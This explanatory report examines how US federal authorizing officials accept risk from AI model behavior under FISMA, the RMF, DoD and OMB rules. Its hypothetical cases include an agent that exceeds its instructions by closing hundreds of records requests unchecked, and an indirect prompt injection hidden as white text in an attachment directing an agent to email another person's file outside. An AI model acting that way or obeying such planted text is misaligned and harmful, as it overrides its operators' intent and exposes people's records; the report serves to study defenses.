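# Authorizing officials and the acceptance of risk from AI model behavior

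## What an official signs when authorizing a federal system

A US federal agency may not run an information system until a senior official, called the authorizing official, has signed an authorization to operate (ATO). The official reviews how the agency has protected the system, judges whether the risk that remains after those safeguards, called the residual risk, is tolerable, and takes responsibility for it in writing. The recorded decision to proceed despite that risk is called risk acceptance. The government designed this procedure for computer security problems such as stolen records, altered files, and servers that stop responding, but agencies now also use it to put AI models into service.

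An official who authorizes a federal system signs to accept its remaining risk. It may be unclear whether that acceptance includes harm done by an AI model running on the system when no intruder has broken in. For example, the model might give a veteran the wrong deadline for an appeal, or close files that it had permission to edit but no good reason to close.

### Where the duty comes from

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires the head of each agency to protect its information and systems in proportion to the harm that could come from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction." The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management, turned that duty into a procedure in Circular A-130, its standing instruction on managing federal information. The circular requires a senior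 official to authorize a system before it operates. By authorizing it, the official explicitly accepts the risk to the agency's operations and assets, to individuals, to other organizations and to the Nation.

A-130 also obliges agencies to follow the Risk Management Framework (RMF). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes federal security standards, maintains it. The current text is NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), which specialists know as SP 800-37 Revision 2. A private company may adopt the guideline or ignore it; a federal agency has no such choice. The framework has seven steps:

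1. Prepare: the agency names the responsible people, decides how much risk it will tolerate and works out what the system is for.
2. Categorize: the system owner, the manager responsible for the system, rates how much harm would follow if its information leaked, changed without authority or became unavailable.
3. Select: the owner picks controls, meaning safeguards such as access rules, logging and encryption, starting from a baseline that matches the rating.
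4. Implement: the owner puts the controls in place and records how.
5. Assess: an assessor checks whether the controls work as intended.
6. Authorize: the authorizing official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
7. Monitor: staff watch the system and its controls for as long as it runs, and keep the official informed.

### From the package to the signature

The official signs during the sixth step, which NIST divides into numbered tasks. In task R-1, the system owner assembles the authorization package and sends it to the official. The package includes the security and privacy plans, which describe the controls, and the assessment reports, which record how well those controls worked. It also includes an executive summary and the plan of action and milestones, which tracks known weaknesses and planned fixes. The official may request any other information relevant to the decision,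 which is one way test results on an AI model can be included.

In Task R-2, the official or a representative reviews the package with the agency's senior information security officer and determines how much risk the system would bring. A separate NIST guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30, divides that judgment into threat, vulnerability, likelihood and impact. If a payroll server lacks a security patch, for example, the vulnerability is the missing patch, and the threat is a criminal group that scans the internet for that flaw. Likelihood combines the chance that the group tries to exploit the flaw with the chance that an attempt does damage. Impact is the damage itself, in this case the theft of several thousand employees' bank details. The assessor rates likelihood and impact on a scale from very low to very high, then looks up the level of risk in a table, where a moderate likelihood of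 a high impact is a moderate risk. The guide also gives number ranges for the ratings, but assessors choose both the ratings and the numbers by judgment.

In task R-3, the agency chooses a response, usually to reduce the risk or to accept it. If the agency reduces the risk, the planned fix goes into the plan of action and milestones, where staff track it. If the official accepts the risk, the weakness stays in the assessment report and staff watch for changes that would make it worse. The official also decides which weaknesses the owner must fix before the system starts and which can wait.

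In Task R-4, the authorizing official decides whether to approve the system. If the official approves it, the system owner receives a signed document that sets terms and conditions, such as limits on what data the system may hold or who may log in, and a date on which the authorization ends. Where an agency monitors a system closely enough, the official can replace the end date with ongoing authorization, which involves reviews at set intervals. A refusal keeps a new system from starting and halts one that is already running. An agency that relies on someone else's system, such as a commercial cloud service, can use a lighter form of approval called an authorization to use. The agency's own official then accepts the risk of using the service based on a package that another organization produced.

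NIST allows only the authorizing official to accept the risk. A designated representative may run meetings, read the package and negotiate with the system owner, but may not make the decision or sign the document. The authorizing official must be a government official, so neither the contractor who built the system nor the company that trained the model inside it can accept the risk on the agency's behalf. More than one official may authorize a system jointly, in which case each is an authorizing official.

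The Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) sets further conditions in *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), known as Instruction 8510.01. The heads of the military departments and defense agencies must appoint an authorizing official for every system and may operate only systems with a current ATO. The official must complete training and have relevant expertise in the technology the system uses, and the official's annual performance review must cover how well he or she manages cybersecurity risk. Read strictly, the expertise requirement means that an official who signs for a system built around a language model should know a fair amount about language models.

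### Broad harm, narrow categories

The framework requires the official to weigh a broader range of harm than the system owner considers when categorizing the system. The official considers harm to individuals, to other organizations and to the Nation, and that list does not limit the harm to data. Four steps earlier, the system owner rates the system low, moderate or high on confidentiality, integrity and availability under FIPS 199, the federal standard for categorization. The standard defines a loss of confidentiality as unauthorized disclosure of information, a loss of integrity as its unauthorized modification or destruction, and a loss of availability as disruption of access to it.

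That rating determines the baseline controls, which the assessor tests, and the results go into the package. The assistant that gave the veteran a wrong deadline draws only on public information, so confidentiality is hardly a concern. Nobody altered the source pages, and the service stayed up. An owner could rate such a system low in good faith, and an assessor could find every control working on the day it gives the wrong answer. The official should weigh the harm to the veteran, but the package may contain nothing about it.

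Integrity, as the standard defines it, does not cover a false answer that a model produces in its normal work, even though people would ordinarily call that answer corrupted information. The definition depends on the word "unauthorized," and the model is authorized to produce sentences. FISMA uses the same word throughout. An executive order that NIST quotes in its introduction likewise describes cybersecurity risk management as protection from "unauthorized access and other cyber threats." The Department of Defense instruction makes officials accountable for "cybersecurity risk" and has no category for a model's conduct.

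Still, an official may consider the risk of wrong answers from a model. SP 800-30 counts human accidents and software failures as sources of threat, alongside hostile actors. NIST also quotes OMB guidance that an agency's wider risk program should cover legal, reputational and political risks. But none of the seven steps requires anyone to collect evidence about what a model will say or do.

Privacy is a useful precedent because the framework once had the same gap there. An agency's use of personal data can harm someone even when every step is authorized, for example when two offices merge their records and draw a false conclusion about that person. When NIST revised the guideline in 2018, it brought privacy risk into the process through privacy plans, privacy assessment reports, and a role for the senior agency official for privacy in reviewing packages for systems that handle personal data.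 SP 800-37 has no equivalent plan, report or reviewer for model behavior.

### Error, misalignment and misuse

Behavioral risk is the risk of harm from what a model says or does. It comes in three kinds, and some fit the official's paperwork better than others. The examples below are hypothetical.

An error is a wrong output from a model that is otherwise doing the job its developers and users intend. For example, the veterans' assistant tells a claimant that she has two years to appeal a decision when she has one, so she misses the date and loses months of back pay. Under task R-2, the impact is easy to describe, but there is no attacker to name as the threat, and the vulnerability is the model's general tendency to make mistakes. The owner cannot list a patch for that in the plan of action and milestones, but might list a warning label or human review of answers.

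Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Suppose an agency uses an AI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer as well as write text) to reduce a backlog of public records requests. The agent closes hundreds of them as duplicates without checking, which shrinks the backlog but doesn't answer the requests, as the office wanted. The security controls may all work, since the agent uses a valid account, has permission to close requests, and has every step logged. A risk assessment normally treats the component being protected and the threat to it as separate, but in this case the agent is both.

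Misuse is harm that a person causes by using a model for a bad purpose. For example, an employee with a legitimate account might ask a department's assistant to search case files and build a profile of a former spouse, and the assistant might comply. Misuse is closest to ordinary security because the adversary is human, the use is unauthorized in the plain sense of FISMA, and agencies have long experience with insiders who abuse their access. The model mostly adds speed and reach, since it can find in a minute what would have taken the employee weeks.

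The causes of a failure are hard to tell apart in practice. If an agent deletes a folder, the log alone may not show whether it misread an instruction, pursued a goal of its own or followed a command that an outsider had hidden in a document. The difference hardly matters to the veteran or the requester, but it matters to the official because each cause calls for different evidence before signing and a different condition in the authorization document.

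### What is in force in December 2026

The official's role remains in place despite an announced overhaul. Civilian agencies still work under FISMA, Circular A-130 and the 2018 text of SP 800-37, and NIST's page for the guideline listed no later revision in May 2026. The Defense Department announced the overhaul, called the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, on September 24, 2025 (Department of War, 2025). It said the five-phase scheme would deliver "real-time cyber defense at operational speed." MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reported that Katie Arrington, then the department's acting chief information officer, had publicly pushed to replace the RMF with something more agile. The trade outlet listed continuous monitoring and "real-time authority to operate" among the construct's ten principles.

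The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* matches each of its five phases to one or more steps of the Risk Management Framework: Design covers Prepare, Categorize and Select; Build covers Implement; Test covers Assess; Onboard covers Authorize; and Operations covers Monitor. The construct reorganizes the work around the life of a system and calls for faster information, but the decision to authorize still comes just before operations begin, which suggests that software would not replace the official's signature.

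The announcement did not cancel the older instruction either. Six weeks later, CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), from a Defense Department information center, still showed 8510.01 among the governing policies. The Department of War's *Library*, the chief information officer's policy page, also showed it in July 2026 and listed no directive to put the construct into effect. Because an announcement and a chart do not repeal a signed instruction, the best reading is that a Defense official still signs under 8510.01 and that the construct describes the process the department wants to move toward.

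*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a newer Department of War instruction in force since September 8, 2026, slightly changes the official's work. It confirms that authorizing officials "issue and maintain" ATOs for software that the department rents as an online service. It refers only to "risk management processes" and names neither 8510.01 nor the construct, so its wording would still work if the department retired the RMF. When a software platform supplies standard machine-readable evidence, officials must accept it as grounds for reciprocity, the practice of relying on another office's assessment instead of repeating it. The examples of such evidence are lists of software components, records of how the software was built, security scans and data on whether it runs properly. Officials still decide whether the risk is acceptable, but they have less room to demand a fresh assessment first,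 and none of the listed evidence would show how a model answers a question.

The same Department of War instruction does address model performance, in a passage on AI in software development. For each AI-enabled capability, the department's components must determine the risks of the particular use, set measurable benchmarks, verify before deployment that the capability meets them, and keep monitoring it in operation. A behavioral risk assessment would address similar questions. However, the passage assigns this work to the components and does not require anyone to give the results to the authorizing official. It explicitly links only bias to "existing risk management processes."

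National security systems, which agencies use for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar purposes, have separate rules, and these are changing. NIST's guidelines do not bind such systems unless the officials in charge of them agree. But the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), issued in June, requires the systems to meet or exceed NIST's security standards unless the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, provides otherwise. The memorandum makes agency heads accountable for defending these systems and does not mention authorizing officials. It also lets the committee, and in an emergency the director of the National Security Agency, order an agency to take any lawful action on a system's operation to counter a security threat. This can include changing or switching off a system that an official has already authorized.

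The White House gave the committee 90 days to review all its existing policies and another 90 days after the review to rescind or align the ones it identified. If the review took the full 90 days, the second deadline is December 9, 2026. Defense Department components use one of the committee's documents, Instruction 1253, to categorize their systems, again by confidentiality, integrity and availability.

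## The view that the existing process can cover model behavior

An official who authorizes an ordinary email server already accepts risks that nobody can fully describe. The server runs millions of lines of commercial code, some of it with flaws that the maker has not found. People who might exploit those flaws choose when to attack and change their methods when the defenses change. The official relies on evidence about what the agency can control, such as how quickly it installs patches and what the server can reach. On this view, an AI model is one more component with unknown flaws, and authorizing it is the same kind of decision, though the official needs better evidence in the authorization package.

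Employees are an even closer comparison. An agency gives a new claims clerk an account knowing that the clerk might misread a rule, quietly ignore a supervisor's priorities or sell someone's records. These failings correspond roughly to error, misalignment and misuse, and agencies have long handled them with training, narrow permissions, second signatures and audits. Nobody calculates the chance that a particular clerk will fail in one of these ways. The official who authorizes the claims system accepts the risk that remains after these safeguards.

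Circular A-130 leaves room for officials to accept risk from model behavior, since the risk they accept under it need not come from an attacker. NIST is also designing its lists of safeguards for AI systems to work alongside an organization's existing risk management program and controls. In one respect, a model may be easier to judge than an attacker, because an agency can test it repeatedly before the official signs. It can put a thousand real questions to a benefits assistant and count the wrong answers, but it cannot run repeated trials of how a particular criminal group would attack.

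Federal guidance mostly assumes this view without arguing for it, and the Defense Department has worked out in some detail what it means in practice.

### How a model enters a Defense Department system

The Defense Department's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) is advisory. Military departments and agencies may apply it as they choose, but they must still have an authorization for every system. The department published the first version of the guidance in July 2024 and the second a year later.

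The department divides an AI system into the model and the infrastructure layer that hosts it, which consists of computing power, storage, networks and security monitoring. Only the infrastructure layer gets an authorization to operate (ATO), because an authorization covers a system with a defined boundary, and the department treats a model as a component of a system. The model goes through Assess Only, the route for technology below the system level. Staff assess the model's security and add the results to the authorization package of the system that will contain it.

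Suppose a logistics command wants a model that predicts which truck parts will fail. The system owner takes the servers through the seven steps of the RMF. Meanwhile, data scientists train the model in a development environment that has its own authorization. They scan the model for vulnerabilities, fix what they find and test whether its predictions stay within accepted limits. If administrators later change the servers to close a security hole, the data scientists test the model again in case the fix has affected how it works.

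The team also collects evidence on the model's origin, training, software components, later changes, and results in scans and tests. This evidence goes into the servers' authorization package. A security control assessor reviews the package, and the authorizing official makes one decision on the whole system. When a team adds a model to a system that is already authorized, the same evidence goes into the package, usually without a new authorization.

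If a scan finds a serious flaw that the team cannot repair before deployment, the authorizing official can either refuse to authorize the system or use the plan of action and milestones to justify deploying it. The justification must note the risks of using the system with that flaw. The official has wide discretion and in some cases may even accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system at all, with a written justification and an exception to policy.

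Supporters of the view think behavioral risk needs this mechanism. A team could record that the model misses one failing brake part in fifty, explain that mechanics will still inspect every truck, and let the official decide. However, the Defense Department wrote the rule about unfixable flaws for findings from security scans of the infrastructure and applications. A poor accuracy result would not trigger the rule unless the team or the official chose to treat it as a finding.

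### Model performance and the official's responsibility

In its discussion of authorization, the Defense Department makes three statements about the official's position:

- Authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance."
- Performance metrics should nevertheless inform their decisions about risk.
- Transparency about how developers built and trained the model allows officials to accept the risks of using it, because the evidence will show them its capabilities, its risks and the protective measures taken.

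These statements are consistent if "responsible" refers to the work of making the model perform well. An officer who clears a truck for the road did not build its brakes, but he should read the brake test and is accountable for sending the truck out. Likewise, the data scientists would be responsible for lowering the model's error rate, and the official for deciding whether the remaining errors are tolerable in that use. The view depends on this reading, which fits the third statement because that statement refers to the risks of using AI systems without limiting them to security.

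An official could also read the first statement more narrowly. If a bad prediction strands a convoy, the official could call it a performance problem and therefore someone else's responsibility. The department does not say who that would be. It leaves performance expectations to the Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of resources from its Chief Digital and AI Officer, and to guidance for particular uses. Neither the toolkit's place in the process nor the word "inform" establishes how poor a result must be to justify a refusal.

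Transparency is also harder to get for commercial models. The department can ask its own data scientists how they trained a model, but a vendor may disclose little. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) expect most organizations to acquire large language models with little or no means of determining the risks of running them. *SAFE-AI*, their report for MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, calls models "essentially opaque." An official who authorizes a system built on a purchased model would therefore have to rely on tests of what the model does. The department recommends adding the results of such tests to the package, and the case for the existing process would be stronger if the department required them.

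### Lists that match AI threats to controls

Better evidence depends on assessors knowing what to look for. Most learned on conventional systems, and NIST's SP 800-53, the standard catalog of safeguards, was not written with language models in mind, though three lists now connect its controls to AI.

The Defense Department's list, an appendix to the guide, gives the threats at each stage of a system's life and then the controls to consider, with separate columns for the infrastructure layer and the model. The model column was the main addition in version 2. The department pairs each group of threats with a general mitigation, so an assessor still has to work out which control addresses which threat.

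Kressel and colleagues make that connection in their table, which has about 40 rows, each covering one threat. It assigns controls to four parts of a system: its environment, the AI platform, the model and the data. In all, they select 100 controls from the catalog and supply questions for assessors to ask system owners. They also describe the residual risk for each threat, which an official needs to know before accepting that risk. On zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that nobody has yet reported, they write that AI systems often have poorly understood failure modes and that none of the listed safeguards can rule out such attacks.

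MITRE's report directly supports this view in its discussion of the RMF, though it is not government policy. Kressel and colleagues add AI considerations to three of the seven steps (Prepare, Select and Assess). For instance, they suggest that agencies bring in AI specialists and reconsider how much AI risk they will tolerate. They consider the other four steps, including Authorize, largely unaffected.

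NIST has been preparing its own lists, called overlays, which adapt a standard set of controls to a particular kind of system. The latest text is an annotated outline that NIST (2026) prepared for a January workshop. It covers only predictive AI, meaning models that produce forecasts or scores, and its two example uses are predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants. The outline assumes that the agency has rated its system as moderate impact and already has the matching baseline of controls. It explains how 11 example controls apply to AI and names dozens more for possible inclusion.

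Some of those explanations do concern behavior. NIST warns under the impact analysis control that a minor configuration change could significantly alter a model's behavior, and it widens the analysis to cover such effects. Under the quality metrics control, it expects agencies not to deploy a model that falls short of the metrics they set.

NIST has yet to publish the overlays for chatbots and agents. In May, Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that Victoria Pillitteri of NIST expected the draft for predictive AI that summer. The project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed nothing newer than the January outline after an October 20 update. The update renamed the project because a September executive order directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial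 intelligence." NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. NIST (2025) has also proposed, if resources allow, connecting the controls to its draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, which would help with intentional harm by users.

### Three failures traced through the controls

Three hypothetical failures show how much these lists cover. In the first, a stranger's hidden instructions take over an agent that handles public records requests. In the second, an assistant for veterans gives a false deadline. In the third, the records agent closes requests that nobody told it to close. The table shows the nearest match in each list for each failure.

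| Failure | Defense Department | Kressel and colleagues | NIST outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Names injection attacks; lists input validation and monitoring | Separate rows for direct and indirect injection, each with controls | Detection of unauthorized commands, written for predictive AI |
| Confident false answer | No named threat; lists output filtering | No row; nearest is AI bias | Quality metrics, framed as resistance to attack |
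| Agent exceeds its instructions | No named threat; lists least privilege and emergency shutoff | A row for "excessive agency," with controls | Least privilege, explicitly including AI agents |

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. For example, a requester could attach a document with instructions, in white text on a white background, for the agent to email another person's file to an outside address. Kressel and colleagues pair this attack with six controls, including input validation, system monitoring and least privilege, which limits an account to the access its work requires. The system owner could strip hidden text from attachments, block the agent's account from sending external mail and alert staff when it tries. An assessor could then plant instructions in 50 test documents and record how many of the attacks succeed.

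Some attempts will still succeed. Kressel and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions can come from any data source outside the agency's control and may not look malicious. But the official now has a named threat, tested safeguards and a description of the remaining risk, which is roughly what he or she would have for a conventional attack. The block on external mail matters most, because it works even when the model follows the hidden instructions.

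Kressel and colleagues reproduce a NIST list of 12 AI risks that includes "confabulation," the kind of error the veterans' assistant made when it confidently gave a false deadline, but their own table of threats has no row for it. They put reliability outside the scope of their report because they do not consider it directly related to security. Their row on AI bias mentions inaccurate results, but they attribute these to problems in the data or the model and recommend controls such as tracking where data came from. Elsewhere in the report, false answers appear only as something an attacker can exploit, for example by finding a name that a model tends to invent and publishing something under it.

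An agency could extend other controls to cover model behavior. The Defense Department lists output filtering, and NIST proposes it for the predictive overlay. The owner of the veterans' assistant could use output filtering to check every date in an answer against the official page before the veteran sees it. The Defense Department also lists a control called "predictable behavior," but it covers only how a system behaves when it receives invalid input, and the veteran's question is valid.

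The quality metrics control comes closest to what the official needs, since an agency could set a minimum accuracy for answers about appeal deadlines and withhold the assistant until it met that minimum. However, NIST presents the metrics as a way to measure resistance to known attacks. The control is also absent from the moderate baseline, so an owner who follows only the baseline would never apply it. An official can still receive good evidence about false answers under the current process, but only if someone decides to produce it.

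Kressel and colleagues use the term "excessive agency" for an AI component with more access or independence than it needs. Their controls include least privilege, separation of duties and the removal of unnecessary functions. They also advise developers to require human approval for all of the component's actions. If the records agent's account has no deletion rights, the agent can't delete a mailbox even if it exceeds its instructions, and the official can check the account's permissions before signing.

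The protection is weaker when the agent misuses access that it does need. The records agent needs permission to close requests, so least privilege cannot stop it from closing hundreds without checking. Human approval would catch the mistake, but an employee would have to read each request, which would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. A daily limit on closures, with staff reviewing a sample, would take less staff time and keep the damage small. The official can then accept the remaining risk knowing roughly how large the damage could get, although none of these controls measures how likely the agent is to ignore its instructions.

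### The objection that security controls address attackers

Critics of this approach object that security controls exist to stop attackers and do not address the model's own conduct. The origins of these lists support that objection. The Defense Department and Kressel and colleagues both rely on ATLAS, MITRE's public catalog of techniques that adversaries have used or demonstrated against AI systems. NIST builds its overlays by mapping a taxonomy of attacks to controls, and it labels each control explained in the January outline with the identifier of at least one attack.

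Finishing the overlays in the same way would probably leave the gap open. The draft of NIST's next taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and is open for comment until December 18. The final taxonomy should improve defenses against prompt injection. But when an assistant misstates a deadline in reply to an honest question, there is no attacker whose goals or knowledge could be classified.

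Supporters of the existing process can reply that a control limits damage whatever the cause. Kressel and colleagues include backups and emergency power among their 100 controls, and both are as useful after a storm as after sabotage. An agent that cannot send external mail will not leak a file that way, whether a stranger hijacked it, it misread a request or it was pursuing a goal of its own. Uncertainty about a model's motives therefore matters less to the official, who can identify the worst action the model's permissions allow and decide whether the agency could tolerate it.

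Government security bodies have also begun to treat a model's own conduct as part of their work. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is joint guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. Actions are "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take them. Most of the measures the guidance recommends are familiar, such as technical controls, monitoring, keeping evidence and shutting the activity down, and the agencies link them to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework.

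The definition of an incident may widen. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. The report covers harm from malfunction, misuse and unintended actions as well as from attacks. NIST lists an update to its incident response guidelines as future work.

This reply works well for agents but poorly for false answers. The assistant that gives the wrong deadline stays within its permissions and its operator's limits, so it would not cause a control incident under the joint definition. Restricting its access would not help, because the harm comes from its answer, and answering questions is its job. The joint practices are also voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organizations that train or evaluate advanced agents, though the practices may also apply to organizations that deploy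 such agents.

The gap may not require a new kind of decision. NIST invited reviewers of the January outline to suggest controls missing from its catalog, and it has already expanded the RMF once, to include privacy. A new control could require the owner to test a model's answers against an accuracy threshold set in advance and to include the results in the authorization package. The official would still decide whether to accept the residual risk, but would have evidence about the harm most likely to reach the veteran.

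## The view that a different official should accept behavioral risk

Even with better evidence in the authorization package, the question of who should judge it would remain. Suppose tests show that the veterans' assistant gives a wrong appeal deadline in one answer out of 400. Whoever decides whether that is tolerable needs to know how many veterans ask about deadlines, how many check the date elsewhere, what they lose if they miss an appeal, and how often the clerks on the phone line get the same date wrong. The director of the appeals program knows most of this or can find out in a morning, while an authorizing official whose career was in network security probably doesn't know it.

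On this view, the program director should accept the risk of what the model says and does, and the authorizing official should continue to accept the risks of intrusion and outage. The director is the mission owner, the person who answers for the results of the program or operation that uses the model. The director can also change how staff use the model. If one wrong date in 400 is too many, the director can have a clerk confirm every date or limit the assistant to questions about forms. The authorizing official can write such a condition into the authorization but does not run the office that has to follow it.

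Incentives partly support this view. Superiors blame a security official for a breach and rarely thank one for a shorter queue, so the safe choice for that official is to refuse or delay. A mission owner is harmed both by a bad tool and by the lack of a good one. But the mission owner usually wants the tool, may already have promised the savings, and will not personally lose any back pay. Giving mission owners the decision therefore requires some check on their enthusiasm.

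### The second signature in civilian agencies

OMB already requires a separate acceptance of risk for some uses of AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, sets the rules for high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as deciding who qualifies for benefits, diagnosing patients and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer.

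Suppose the veterans' agency wants a model to recommend whether to grant disability claims. The program office first tests the model in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If the vendor will not share its code or data, the office may send the model questions and study the answers. The office then writes an impact assessment covering the model's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the costs, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system looks for concerns and gaps. The agency must include the reviewer's comments in the assessment and give them to the person accepting the risk at the time of the decision. That person must also sign the assessment.

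Vought encourages agencies to choose signers who are "accountable for the mission outcome," which is the core of the mission-owner view. He says this acceptance is separate from the authorization process under Circular A-130 and does not replace it. The disability model therefore needs signatures from both the authorizing official, for the information system as a whole, and the mission owner, for the functions that depend on AI.

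The mission owner also signs for a different set of risks. Vought's list of causes of harm begins with inaccurate or misleading outputs. It also includes outputs that make deliberate harm easier and manipulation of the model, so it covers error and most misuse. He does not name misalignment, although unreliable outputs and unsafe actions would cover most of its effects. The list leaves out some risks to the data used to train or run the model, which the authorizing official's process already addresses. Of the federal rules discussed so far, these come closest to having a named person accept behavioral risk as such.

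The memorandum's independent review has two weaknesses. First, the reviewer must be independent only of the system's development, and nothing in the memorandum stops the reviewer from working for the signer. Second, the signer may sign without answering a damaging comment. The earlier Biden administration memorandum gave this review to the Chief AI Officer or an advisory board (Langevin, 2026, *Who Governs Government AI?*, Federation of American Scientists).

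The other is the definition of high-impact AI. The veterans' assistant only answers questions, and the agency bases no decisions on its answers. The list of uses presumed to be high-impact concerns decisions and actions by agencies, though one could argue that the veteran's own choice of when to appeal is also a decision with a significant effect. If the agency concludes that the assistant is not high-impact, Vought's rules require neither an impact assessment nor a signature. The mistake that costs a claimant months of back pay could then get past both officials, because it is not a security failure for the authorizing official or a high-impact use for the mission owner.

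### Waivers and pilots

The Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of the requirements for a particular application after determining in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. Read literally, this power extends to the impact assessment, including its signature. If the assessment were waived, the waiver would be the main record that anyone had weighed the risk.

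The Chief AI Officer may not delegate this power and must certify every year that each waiver is still valid, report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and ensure that the agency publishes a summary. Small, short pilot programs are exempt from the requirements if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the practices where practicable.

Analysts disagree about how permissive the waiver standard is. Langevin considers it broader than the one it replaced. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes it as the earlier process with a new duty to disclose waivers publicly. Brookings' reading seems more accurate, because the Biden administration used the same phrase about critical agency operations in its October 2024 rules for national security systems.

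Langevin is more persuasive on whether agencies can carry out the rules. Some Chief AI Officers are career officials with staff and technical expertise, while others hold the post alongside unrelated jobs. Most agencies published compliance plans in September and October 2025, and the plans vary a good deal. The Department of Homeland Security described a written risk assessment and an annual review for each waiver. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small agency in the justice system, was still developing its waiver policy. The Department of Labor had an assessment form that assigned each use a risk category, but Langevin found no public copy of it. A mission owner in a small agency may have to sign for the risk with little expert help.

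### National security systems since June 2026

M-25-21 does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system, and elements of the intelligence community need not follow its practices for high-impact AI. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which the Executive Office of the President (2024) issued in October 2024 under National Security Memorandum 25, set separate rules for AI in national security systems.

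The framework banned some uses. For example, agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. For high-impact uses, an agency had to test the AI in a realistic setting and document how it might fail. It could use the AI only if the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. Where practicable, an independent reviewer evaluated the AI and gave the results to the agency's AI governance board. The minimum practices also called for clear human accountability and for senior leaders to approve uses with significant risks. Unlike M-25-21, they did not include a signed acceptance by a named person.

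Chief AI Officers could waive these practices too, after consulting civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials. A waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed. The permitted grounds were close to those in M-25-21 but also included exceptionally grave damage to national security. Reporting was faster and less public. The Chief AI Officer had to tell agency leaders immediately and the national security adviser within three days. The public would learn only how many waivers each department had granted and how many were active.

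The framework almost certainly no longer applies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance." It does not name the framework, but the framework existed to carry out Memorandum 25, so it is hard to see what else the phrase would refer to.

NSPM-11 also ordered the Committee on National Security Systems and the director of OMB to issue a replacement policy on governing AI in these systems within 90 days, by September 3. The policy should match M-25-21 as far as appropriate, which could require the mission owner's signature in national security work for the first time. As of early December, the government does not appear to have published it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the relevant rules may be secret.

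National security agencies have general duties but no publicly known government-wide procedure for accepting behavioral risk. NSPM-11 requires them to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward a given set of objectives, which is closer to the problem of misalignment than anything in the security rules. It does not specify who decides whether a system is steerable enough.

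NSPM-11 holds commanders, directors and agency heads accountable for meeting its obligations on civil liberties, surveillance and privacy. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, read this more broadly, as placing accountability for AI with the people who already have authority over the mission. Horowitz, a former Defense Department official, sees more continuity than change from the Biden memorandum and thinks the principle is right, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to apply it. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text only pays lip service to constitutional rights. A commander's general accountability is also weaker than a signature in one practical respect, because it takes effect after something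 goes wrong and does not require the commander to read anything beforehand.

### How weapons programs accept safety risk

Engineers who build weapons and aircraft for the Defense Department have long used a separate process for accidents. It is based on MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard the department issued in 2012. A safety team looks for hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to unintended death, injury or damage even if nobody attacks the system, and removes or reduces them where it can. According to *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a page on the defense acquisition reference site AcqNotes, programs must assess hazards from AI and autonomy within this process.

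The team rates each hazard by severity and probability. A catastrophic hazard could kill someone or cause at least $10 million in losses. A critical one could leave someone with a permanent partial disability or put at least three people in the hospital. A marginal one could cost a worker at least a day on the job, and a negligible one does less than that. The two ratings together give the level of risk:

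| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The level of a risk determines who may accept it. Conference slides from 2012 hosted by NDIA, a defense industry association, quote the department's policy at the time. The program manager accepted medium and low risks, and the program executive officer, who supervises a group of programs, accepted serious ones. High risks went to the component acquisition executive, the senior acquisition official of a military department or agency. The responsible official had to accept the risk before the program exposed people, equipment or the environment to it.

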